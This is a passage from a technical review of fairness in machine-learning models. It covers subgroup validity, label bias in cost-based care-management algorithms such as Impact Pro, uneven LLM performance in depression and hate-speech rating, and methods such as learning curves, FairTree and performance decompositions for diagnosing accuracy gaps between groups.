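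Using a single linear classifier for all groups, instead of a separate one for each, can lower accuracy by at least 25 percentage points. This happens when a yes/no feature's relation to the label is reversed between groups, as in the earlier example with groups A and B. If all four combinations of feature and group are equally common, a single linear classifier gets at least one of them wrong, while separate classifiers get all four right.

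Separate models have less data to learn from, however. Dwork and colleagues bound how far a chosen model's error can exceed that of the best model available. With n records from a group, the excess is at most

√[(2/n) log(2M/δ)]

where M is the number of candidate models and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 candidates and δ = .05, the bound is 4.6 percentage points for 10,000 records and 22 points for 434 records, the size of each group in Rai and colleagues' study. Actual errors are usually smaller than such guarantees, but they shrink with more data in a similar way.

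Records from other groups can help if the groups are similar enough. Dwork and colleagues measure similarity by Δ, the most that one model's margin over another can differ between any two groups. Their method trains a model for each group on that group's records at full weight and everyone else's at a reduced weight. With the numbers above, the guarantee is stronger without the other groups' records only once a group has about 8,500 of its own if Δ is .05, or about 530 if the groups differ more and Δ is .2.

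They tested the method with linear regression on dozens of public datasets. The datasets lacked demographic information, so the researchers used an arbitrary yes/no feature in place of group membership. The method reduced error on many datasets and increased it on far fewer. When they trained each group's model only on that group's records, a single model that included group membership did significantly better than the separate models on a number of datasets.

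Like the reduced weights, the shared layer in Gupta and colleagues' network lets each group benefit from the others' data. Gupta and colleagues expect the layer to matter more as groups become narrower, for example when researchers combine gender with race. Dwork and colleagues leave open how far to subdivide groups.

### Suppressing group information

Some researchers do the opposite and try to stop a model from using anything that reveals a person's group. In adversarial training, one part of a network predicts the label while another predicts the group from the same internal features. Training rewards features that help predict the label and penalises those that help predict the group. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Huang and Paul that does this to make text classifiers work across authors of different ages, genders and countries.

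*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes how a model can wrongly learn to treat words for a group as signs of toxicity if they appear too often in abusive training examples. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found an extreme case in Perspective, an automated toxicity detector. Among comments about gay people, it correctly flagged 87 as hate speech and wrongly flagged 508, so about 85% of its flags were wrong. Detectors also wrongly flagged a comment that began "Gay people are awesome".

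Suppressing words that reveal race can do harm when the relation between words and label really differs between groups. Black participants in the Facebook study used "I" words more often, so those words help reveal race, and adversarial training would tend to remove them from the model. The model would then lose a useful marker for white participants without improving its predictions for black participants.

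Developers can also penalise differences in performance between groups directly. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, tried this with a language model trained on mental-health text, using transcripts of clinical interviews. Balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on people with depression and its accuracy on people without it, started at 71% for black, 50% for Hispanic and 75% for white participants. The penalty brought all three to between 56% and 58%, but the model reached these similar scores by classifying almost everyone as depressed.

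Training the model to reduce error in the group with the highest error worked better. Balanced accuracy was 72% for black participants and 78% for Hispanic participants, but fell to 65% for white participants.

### Large language models and depression

Large language models can rate depression more accurately for some groups than others, even without training on a set of interviews that one group might dominate. Junias and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini one labelled interview as an example and asked it to classify the others. Its balanced accuracy was 84% for black, 69% for Hispanic and 66% for white participants. Black participants had the best results, the reverse of what Rai and colleagues found on Facebook.

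However, the interviews included only nine depressed black participants and three depressed Hispanic participants. Diagnosing one more of them correctly would raise balanced accuracy by almost 6 percentage points for black participants and 17 for Hispanic participants. The researchers repeated the test 20 times with different examples, but this does not make up for having so few depressed participants.

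Results also depend heavily on the choice of model and the wording of the request. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) combined 11 open models with different instructions and scoring methods to make 880 "raters", each of which rated 189 interviews. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in symptom scores, while stable differences between participants accounted for only 10.5%. Reversing the order of the answer letters, without changing what the answers meant, typically led to a 21-percentage-point change in the share of people flagged.

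Comparisons between groups were also unstable. Women reported more severe symptoms than men by .20 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. About 16% of the raters reversed the direction of this difference, and 14% found a significant difference. A group difference found with one model and prompt may therefore disappear with another.

The language of the prompt can also shift ratings. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 social media posts with the same meaning in English and Chinese. GPT-4o's accuracy was similar in both languages, at 44.6% and 43.3%, but Chinese prompts made the models less likely to choose more severe ratings. A clinic that used the same cutoff in both languages could miss severe cases more often among its Chinese-speaking patients.

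### Large language models and hate speech

Toxicity models also perform unevenly across the groups that comments target. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) found accuracies ranging from 41% to 100%, depending on the model and the target group. These figures do not show why performance differs, since comments about one group may be harder to classify.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ruled out that explanation by changing only the name of the group. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published test set, and filled in each one with each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. All four language models they tested had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the difference was 4.4 points.

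The models' explanations also differed by target group. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 Preview missed hate against women, it described the sentence as personal dislike or denied that the sentence attacked a group, but described the same sentence about another group as an attack on a protected group. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer. When Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, the gap for women remained, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. One model also missed more attacks on immigrants, whom the definition does not mention.

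HateCheck gives each template the same correct label for all seven groups, so these data contain no differential subgroup validity. The difference between groups comes from the models, so a group-specific model would be the wrong remedy. Replacing each group's name with a neutral placeholder before classification would remove the gap in these tests, but it would also discard useful information about insults that apply to only one group.

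Who wrote a comment can matter as much as whom it is about. A word that is an insult from an outsider may be friendly among members of the group. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* summarises a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when African Americans wrote them. Some of the error came from the labels, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. These models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately for texts in African American Language than in mainstream English.

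People also disagree about which comments are toxic. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), members of the targeted group and outsiders rated 6,822 posts about eight groups, and the two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

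Some of this disagreement would arise between any two small panels. Each post had about three raters of each kind, and agreement among raters was only moderate. But the differences in ratings were statistically significant overall, and their direction varied by target group. The apparent relation between words and toxicity can therefore change with the choice of raters, even for the same posts.

Suvarna and colleagues treat the targeted group's ratings as correct. Measured against those ratings, existing toxicity detectors averaged 63.6% accuracy, and a model that the researchers trained on such ratings beat the best detector by 5.5%. Because they trained and tested the model on the same kind of ratings, the improvement shows that a model can learn the targeted group's view, but not that moderators should use that view as the correct label.

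## Medical cost as a stand-in for medical need

In the toxicity studies, a comment's label depended on who rated it. US health systems also had to choose a label when they set up care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. Need is hard to measure, and much of this software predicts medical costs instead.

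### How the algorithm ranked patients

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but did not use race.

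The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information from the medical record to the patient's doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

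Cost was a reasonable label. Sicker patients usually cost more, insurers record costs carefully, and one aim of these programmes is to save money. But spending depends on the care people receive as well as the care they need. Black patients at this hospital cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, although everyone in the study had insurance. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

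Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment. Some black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned black patients to a black or a white doctor, and those who saw a black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

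The black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than the white patients but cost only 12% more on average ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). Average spending alone hid the problem, because the higher figure for black patients might suggest that they were getting plenty of care.

### Checking the score against cost and against health

An auditor with only the insurance claims would compare the score with the label it was trained to predict and find it close to calibrated in each group. The next table also compares the score with the number of active chronic conditions, a measure of health.

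| Outcome among patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Costs differed by 3% to 4%, and illness by about 26%. If R is the score, C the next year's cost, H the patient's health and A the patient's group, the two checks found

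E(C | R, A) ≈ E(C | R), but E(H | R, A) ≠ E(H | R)

where E means the average. The score, the patients and the method of checking were the same in both cases, and only the outcome differed. A check for differential prediction therefore can't reveal a fault in the outcome it uses, which is also why biased supervisor ratings were a concern in the job-test studies.

The count of conditions is an imperfect measure of health because it relies on recorded diagnoses, and people who seldom see a doctor have fewer of those. Laboratory results and vital signs are less affected by this problem, and they showed the same pattern. At a given score, black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. For example, their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher.

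Checking predictions against cost can also lead developers towards a harmful repair. Suppose two groups of equal size are equally ill, and each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a white patient's costs but only $1,600 to a black patient's. A pooled model that uses only the number of conditions will predict $1,800 per condition for everyone. It ranks patients correctly by illness but overpredicts black patients' costs and underpredicts white patients'. By Cleary's definition, with cost as the outcome, the model is biased in black patients' favour.

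A group-specific model would remove that error by predicting $8,000 for both a white patient with four conditions and a black patient with five. Its cost predictions would be accurate, but it would rank the two patients as equally needy even though the black patient is sicker. Leaving out race doesn't prevent this if the model uses last year's spending as a feature. Among people with the same illnesses, those who spent less last year will tend to spend less next year, and they are more likely to be black.

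De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore classify the case as one of biased outcomes rather than differential subgroup validity. It still meets the formal condition for differential subgroup validity when the outcome is health and the cost score is the only feature, because the same score corresponds to more illness in one group than in another.

### Training on a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on enrolment in two ways. First, they simulated closing the gap in health by replacing white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation probably overstates what a better label could achieve, because it used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict, and only replaced white patients with black ones.

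For the second estimate, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data. None used race as an input, and they differed only in the label they were trained to predict. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest, among patients left out of training.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
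|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the black share of the highest-risk group. The patients in this new group accounted for less of the total cost, but for almost as much of the avoidable cost, which care management is most likely to reduce. A hospital that wanted to save money would therefore have had little reason to prefer the total-cost label.

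Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had randomly picked the same number of patients from each score level, their share would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Enrolling the same total number of patients by predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the label to an index of health and cost but kept the same features and training process, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

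In an October 2019 letter, New York's health and financial regulators told UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost". That was true but did not answer the criticism that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

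### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Developers often can't get a better label, so they may try to compensate by adding more features. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that an informative new feature will improve predictions of the recorded label but may worsen predictions of the outcome of interest if the label is biased.

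Let Y be the recorded label, as before, and Y* the outcome of interest. One model predicts Y from features X, and a larger one also uses an extra feature Z. Both make the best possible predictions of Y. When researchers test them against Y*, adding Z changes the mean squared error by

V − 2C

Among people with the same X, V is the variance of the larger model's predictions and C is the covariance of those predictions with Y*. Adding Z helps only if C is more than half of V. If C is zero or negative, Z moves predictions in ways that are linearly unrelated to Y* or in the wrong direction, and the error grows.

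For a model that is linear in Z, the formula implies that developers should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it is related only to the label, or is related to the label and the true outcome in opposite directions. Z can also do harm when its weight has the right sign, if that weight is more than twice what it would be in a model trained on Y*.

Race meets the condition in the cost example above. Among people with the same number of illnesses, black people tend to have lower costs but not less need, so adding race improves the cost predictions but worsens the ranking by need. In the colorectal cancer model, by contrast, the label was the disease itself, and adding race raised black patients' predicted risk.

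Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' main example is arrest, the same imperfect label that PATTERN uses. Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another. If one person from each neighbourhood has two past arrests, the first has probably committed about four offences and the second about eight. If the average person commits four, and people tend to move halfway back to that average, the first will commit four more offences and the second six, so the first can expect two new arrests and the second 1.5. Among people with the same number of past arrests, living in the heavily policed neighbourhood therefore predicts more new arrests but fewer new offences.

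Zanger-Tishler and colleagues express this idea in linear equations whose variables all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Policing and offending each affect arrests with a strength of .4, and past and future offending have a correlation of .4. If neighbourhood has no effect on offending, the equations give these mean squared errors for models trained to predict arrests. Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1.00.

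| Features | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting offending |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | .95 | .98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | .84 | 1.14 |

Adding neighbourhood to the model clearly improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of offending. Among people with the same number of past arrests, a one-standard-deviation increase in policing raises predicted arrests by .37 standard deviations, although expected offending is .08 lower.

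The result changes if neighbourhood also affects offending. With the other values unchanged, neighbourhood's relations to arrests and to offending have opposite signs only if this effect is below about .09, but adding neighbourhood increases the error until the effect reaches about .38. The rule about signs therefore identifies only some of the features that increase the error.

Developers can calculate how a feature relates to the recorded label, but not how it relates to an outcome they never observe. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county but not of actual later offending, so they simulated it under different assumptions, which they could not check against the arrest data. If people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, leaving out whether the arrest took place in such an area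 gave better predictions. If they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, including it gave better predictions.

Health data allow a more direct test, because they include measures of illness as well as cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to train two models to predict cost. One model used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. At every programme size, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more of those who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more black patients.

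The smaller model dropped several kinds of feature at once, so the test does not show which of them caused the harm. Both models also still predicted cost rather than medical need. Removing features is mainly useful when developers have no better label, and even a small sample with the true outcome would help them decide which features to remove.

The result holds only for some kinds of label error. If the recorded label differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features, adding information still helps or at least does no harm.

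### Cost labels in 2025 and 2026

Cost remains a common label. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* that programmes in Medicaid, the US insurance scheme for people on low incomes, typically choose patients by predicted cost or predicted hospital and emergency use. *Predicting high-cost healthcare users* (2026) presents new models that rank adults in Norway by future cost, and suggests using them to target prevention. The previous year's costs were among the models' most important features.

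Medicare, the US insurance scheme for older and disabled people, also uses predicted spending to set its payments to private plans. Cost is a more natural label for this purpose, because the payments are meant to stop plans from avoiding expensive patients. But if poor access to care keeps a group's spending too low, a formula that predicts spending accurately will pay plans too little to meet the group's needs.

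*A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026) shows how predicting costs more accurately could make this worse. Its model, Franklin, explained 48% of the variation in log costs among black beneficiaries, compared with 14% for the established HCC model. Among Hispanic beneficiaries, the figures were 55% and 9%. Franklin also put 15.8% of black and 22.9% of Hispanic beneficiaries in the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs, up from 10.1% and 12.2%, while the figure for white beneficiaries fell from 9.6% to 8.8%.

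These predictions closely matched what people spent, so a check against cost would favour Franklin. But cost data can't show whether the low spenders were healthy or going without care. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) describes a different approach, which fits the payment formula to perform well for marginalised groups as well as overall. This approach does not add group membership as a feature, because doing so can reinforce inequities already in the spending data.

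*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested AEquity, a method for comparing labels before building a full model, on the same choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. The paper reports that 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased label. A hospital would still need to have data on a suitable alternative to cost.

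Hospitals may have to make such checks on their own initiative. Runquist (2026) warns that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect unequal treatment, while the federal government is narrowing its requirements. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* includes a checklist for auditing products before purchase and sample terms for vendor contracts.

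Sheth and colleagues question whether care management programmes should rank patients by risk at all. A comatose patient on a ventilator will have high costs but can gain little from care management, while someone who has just started insulin may gain a lot. The team therefore trained a model to predict how much the programme would reduce each patient's emergency visits and hospital stays.

In 2024, researchers compared two ways of ranking high-risk Medicaid patients in Washington State, using data from 9,266 patients. One set of clinics switched to ranking patients by predicted benefit, while another kept ranking them by risk. The switch was associated with 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patients per month, with similar effects across racial groups. However, the clinics were not randomly assigned, and some of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that runs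 the programme and earns money when such visits fall.

Predicted benefit also depends on a label drawn from patients' use of care. A patient whose illness goes untreated and never leads to a hospital visit has no visit to prevent, so the model may rank that patient low. Emergency use could also cause the opposite error, ranking black patients too high, because the black patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study visited emergency departments nearly twice as often as the white patients but made fewer outpatient visits.

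## Tests that separate the three causes

A model can be less accurate for one group even when the same rule is best for both. Suppose that in each of two groups, 90% of people with a feature and 60% of people without it have the outcome, and that 80% of the first group but only 20% of the second have the feature. Both rates are above one half, so the most accurate rule predicts the outcome for everyone. It is right for 84% of the first group and 66% of the second. The labels are correct, more records would not improve the rule, and the feature has the same relation to the outcome in both groups. Accuracy is lower in the second group because more of its members lack the feature, and outcomes are harder to predict for people without it.

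An auditor who finds such a gap needs more than one test to work out whether it arises in this way or from one of three problems: features that predict the outcome differently across groups, too few records from one group, or biased labels.

### Which gaps to expect

Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, to predict when a model will perform unequally across groups. The features cause the outcome in some graphs, as smoking causes disease, and the outcome causes the features in others, as disease causes symptoms. In each case, groups can differ in the cause or in the effect, which gives four simple patterns.

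| Pattern | What differs between groups | What is the same | What explains a pooled model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each feature value is | Outcome rate at each feature value | Features |
| Outcome shift | Outcome rate at each feature value | How common each feature value is | Neither features nor outcome |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | Features among people with the same outcome | Outcome |
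| Presentation shift | Features among people with the same outcome | How common the outcome is | Neither features nor outcome |

The example above is covariate shift. The "red rash" question is closer to presentation shift, because the same disease produces different answers in different groups. Real data often combine several patterns.

In the last column, a variable explains a gap if the gap disappears once the groups have the same mix of that variable. To check this for group a, Pfohl and colleagues weight each person in the whole population by P(A = a | V), the probability that someone with that person's value of the variable V belongs to group a. They then subtract the population's weighted average performance from group a's actual performance.

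In the example, if the groups are equally large, people with the feature get a weight of .2 in the comparison with the second group, and people without it get a weight of .8. The weighted accuracy for the whole population is 66%, the same as the second group's, so the feature explains the gap. For a pooled model, controlling for the features this way tests whether P(Y | X, A) equals P(Y | X). A difference of zero does not prove that the two probabilities are equal, because errors at some feature values can offset errors at others.

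The test also can't detect a bad model. Under covariate shift, a pooled model that performs badly at certain feature values does so for members of every group with those values, so the weighted difference is still zero. If a model was trained on too few records from 85-year-olds, controlling for age will make the gap disappear, even though the developers could fix the underlying problem by collecting more records.

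Pfohl and colleagues simulated each pattern with 50,000 training records and 20,000 test records, and the results largely matched the predictions. They then used California census records to predict who earned over $50,000 and who had public health insurance. Differences in the features explained much of the difference in performance across racial and ethnic groups on the income task, but generally not on the insurance task.

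### When the data leave people out

These methods assume that the data represent the population in which people will use the model. Pfohl and colleagues show that the effect of a biased sample depends on what determines who enters it. If selection depends only on the features and group membership, the relation between features and outcome within each group stays the same, as it does under range restriction. If selection depends only on the outcome, the best model that uses group membership will give the wrong probabilities, but people with the same score will still have the same outcome rate in every group. If selection depends on the outcome together with either the features or the group, people with the same score can have different outcome rates in different groups.

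In one simulation, the data include half of the positive cases from one group and a quarter from the other, along with 80% of the negative cases from both. Suppose that in each group, half of the people with a certain feature value have the outcome. In the data, the rates for these people would be 38% and 24%, so a test would find a difference that does not exist in the population.

The same selection can hide a real difference. If the true rates are 40% and 57%, both groups have a rate of 29% in the data. A model that predicts 29% for everyone with that feature value will look accurate in each group, but it underestimates the risk by 11 points in one group and 28 in the other. Neither a disaggregated evaluation nor a test for dependence on group membership can reveal this without outside knowledge of who is missing.

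### Does group membership improve predictions?

The most direct test for differential subgroup validity is to train one model without group membership and another that includes it and lets each feature's effect differ by group, then compare their losses on held-out records. For linear models, this is close to the moderated regression used in the job-test studies.

The loss should measure the quality of the probabilities. Log loss, a common choice, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the outcome occurs, the loss is .22 for a prediction of .8 and .69 for a prediction of .5. Measures that depend on a cutoff are harder to interpret. In Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, adding group membership to the model improved log loss wherever the relation between features and outcome differed across groups, except when the features already revealed the group.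 But it often raised sensitivity (the share of positive cases caught) and lowered specificity (the share of negative cases correctly cleared), or the reverse.

Group membership improved predictions for nearly every racial and ethnic group on the insurance task, but the improvements were smaller on the income task. One group in the income data, which combined Native Americans, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders, had only 8,910 of about 950,000 records. Its members had different outcome rates from other people with the same score. Separate models corrected this, but adding race and ethnicity as a feature did not. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the model with the added feature may have fitted this group poorly because the group had so few records, so a developer who tried only that model could have missed the problem.

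Checking calibration by group complements the comparison of losses because it tests the score people use rather than all the features behind it. This is usually done by sorting people into bins by score and comparing the groups' outcome rates within each bin. On both census tasks, the curves looked only slightly miscalibrated, but the weighted test still found differences for nearly all groups on the insurance task. A score can also pass this check and still be bad, as the redlining bank's did.

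Neither method works well when the features reveal group membership, because a flexible pooled model can then learn a separate rule for each group. Adding group membership to the model then does not improve it, even if the relation between features and outcome differs across groups. This is harmless unless the labels are biased.

### Splitting a gap into two parts

When both the features and their relation to the outcome differ between groups, an auditor may want to know how much each difference contributes to a gap. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for comparing a model's performance in two populations. The method relies on feature values that occur in both populations, because outcome rates can't be compared at a value that occurs in only one.

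If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of the two populations with feature value x, the shared distribution gives that value a weight proportional to

p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

This is large where a value is common in both populations and small where it is rare in either. In practice, analysts train a classifier to predict which population a record comes from and calculate the weights from its predictions.

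In the example that opened this discussion, the shared distribution is half people with the feature and half people without it. The calculation then has three steps:

- Moving from the first group's own mix to the shared mix lowers accuracy from 84% to 75%.
- Switching from the first group's outcomes to the second's, with the mix held fixed, leaves it at 75%.
- Moving from the shared mix to the second group's own mix lowers it to 66%.

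The whole 18-point gap therefore comes from the features, and none of it from the relation.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on problems they had created. In one test, they trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, leaving out education, and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a difference in how the features related to employment. When the researchers added education and trained a new model, again only on West Virginians, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. The apparent difference between the states came from leaving out education.

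Another test used a model trained only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone. The method correctly attributed the loss of accuracy to feature values that were rare or absent in the training data. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young people, reweighting the existing records was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

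The method also helps explain why suppressing group information can fail. Cai and colleagues applied it to a satellite image classifier trained to represent images from different times and places similarly. This training reduced the part of the performance drop due to differences in the features but increased the part due to differences in how the features relate to the outcome, and the classifier did no better than an ordinary one.

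However, *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) notes that such splits depend on which group's outcomes serve as the reference. Suppose a rule is 90% accurate for people with a feature and 60% accurate for people without it in one group, and 70% and 60% accurate in another. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second have the feature, overall accuracy is 84% and 62%, a gap of 22 points. If an analyst changes the feature mix first, the features account for 18 points and the relation for 4. Changing the relation first gives 6 points for the features and 16 for the relation. Using the shared distribution gives 12 for the features and 10 for the relation. All three calculations are correct, so reporting only one can mislead readers.

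Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, also estimate how much each feature contributes to each part, with confidence intervals. They build on the Oaxaca–Blinder method, which economists have used since 1973 to study pay gaps. For each feature, they measure how well a change involving that feature explains where performance rises or falls, then average its contribution over the possible combinations with other features.

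Feng and colleagues' motivating example is a model that predicts hospital readmission and works badly for heart failure patients. If a few diagnoses account for the gap in performance, the hospital can investigate whether those patients really have the diagnoses more often or doctors record them differently. Retraining may be enough in the first case, but in the second the hospital might do better to change how doctors record diagnoses. They caution that a large contribution from the relation between features and outcome can reflect a real difference between groups, measurement error, different definitions of the outcome or a missing feature, so the size of the contribution isn't enough to identify its cause.

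### Adding records from the smaller group

Developers can test whether a group has too few records by training the model on increasingly large samples and plotting its error for that group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, fit these learning curves with the formula

error = αn^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of records. The first term shrinks as records accumulate, while δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If α is 1, β is .5 and δ is .20, the error is 30% with 100 records, 25% with 400 and 21% with 10,000. A falling curve suggests that more records would help, and a flat one suggests that they wouldn't.

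The formula reflects a split of each group's error into three parts, which Chen and colleagues define by imagining many models trained on different random samples:

- *Noise* is the error of the best possible prediction from the available features.
- *Bias* is the extra error that arises because the models' typical prediction differs from the best one, often because the type of model is too simple.
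- *Variance* is the part that arises because individual models differ from the typical one.

More records mainly reduce variance, a more flexible model can reduce bias, and only new features can reduce noise. If noise differs between groups, a model without new features can equalize their errors only by making predictions for one group worse than necessary. In the example with 84% and 66% accuracy, the difference in noise accounts for the entire gap.

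The floor δ combines noise and bias, so a flat curve doesn't show whether the features are weak or the model is too simple. Trying a more flexible model on the same features can help distinguish the two, because any improvement must come from lower bias or variance. Noise is hard to estimate, especially with many features, and the available methods need further assumptions about the data.

Chen and colleagues applied the approach to income records for 32,561 people. Their model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. This gap shrank by 40% when they increased the training sample from 1,000 to 10,000 records. A developer working with the smaller sample could therefore have mistaken a shortage of data for a deeper problem. But the false positive rate was also unequal, at 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women, and they estimated from the fitted curves that this gap would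 remain about 8 points even with unlimited data.

They also looked for the occupations where the miss rates differed most. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. The rates were much closer in other occupations, at 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. The features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case recording more specific types of management job might help.

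A small group can have the lowest error. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients from doctors' and nurses' notes, the model made its smallest errors for Hispanic patients, who were only 3.4% of the sample. In a third dataset, of book reviews, the model predicted ratings less accurately for female authors than for male authors, and the curves suggested that collecting more reviews of women's books could remove the gap. Chen and colleagues treated the recorded labels as correct in these experiments because biased labels were outside the scope of their work.

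### Patterns in a model's errors

*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents a newer method that also separates bias from variance but defines the terms differently. The method examines one trained model's residuals, the differences between its predictions and the recorded outcomes. "Bias" is a difference between groups in the average residual, and "variance" is a difference between groups in how widely the residuals vary. The method is adapted from psychometrics, and these two differences correspond to the overprediction and unequal standard errors that testing researchers look for.

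To check whether a model's errors change with age, FairTree sorts the test records by age, subtracts the average residual from each residual, and keeps a running total of the results. If the errors are unrelated to age, the total stays near zero. If the model consistently predicts too high for young people and too low for older ones, the total rises and then falls, and its peak marks the age at which the errors change. A similar total of squared residuals detects a change in spread. The method then splits the records at the age with the clearest break and searches each part again, using other characteristics as well as age. Analysts don't have to choose age bands in advance, so they avoid the risk that a band will hide a problem by mixing affected and unaffected people.

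Debelak tested FairTree on simulated essay scores from 1 to 4. With 500 essays, the better of its two versions detected a difference of .25 in average error between groups 91% of the time when the smaller group had written 100 essays, but only 32% of the time when it had written 50. In simulations where essay topic caused the errors and boys and girls favoured different topics, FairTree always detected a problem but correctly identified topic as the source in only 66% of trials.

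In census data, Debelak added a constant error for people under 25 and random errors for people who worked over 55 hours a week. The same version found both changes but classified each as a mixture of bias and variance, probably because a large sample makes even trivial differences significant. A slower version classified both correctly.

A difference in residual variance between groups is not enough to identify the cause. Debelak suggests that it often means a group lacks enough good data. It could also mean that the group's outcomes are harder to predict, which more records of the same kind would not change. With yes/no outcomes, the variance also depends on how common the outcome is. It is .25 if a model correctly predicts a 50% risk for everyone in a group, and .09 if it correctly predicts a 10% risk.

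### Checking the labels

None of these methods can detect label bias from the features and recorded labels alone, because a recorded rate of 40% could be accurate or could result from recording only half of the positive cases.

Developers need a second measure of the outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, compared medical costs with patients' illnesses. The second measure must not share the first one's error, so reconvictions are a poor check on arrests. Alternatively, experts can relabel a random sample from each group without seeing the original label or the person's group. The sample should include cases with negative labels, because any missed positives will be among them.

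*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* shows how biased labels can affect a model even when correct labels are available for checking. The researchers used 192,090 mammograms and trained a network to separate dense from less dense breast tissue. To bias the training labels, they chose 30% of the patients in the second-highest density category within one subgroup and labeled their images as less dense.

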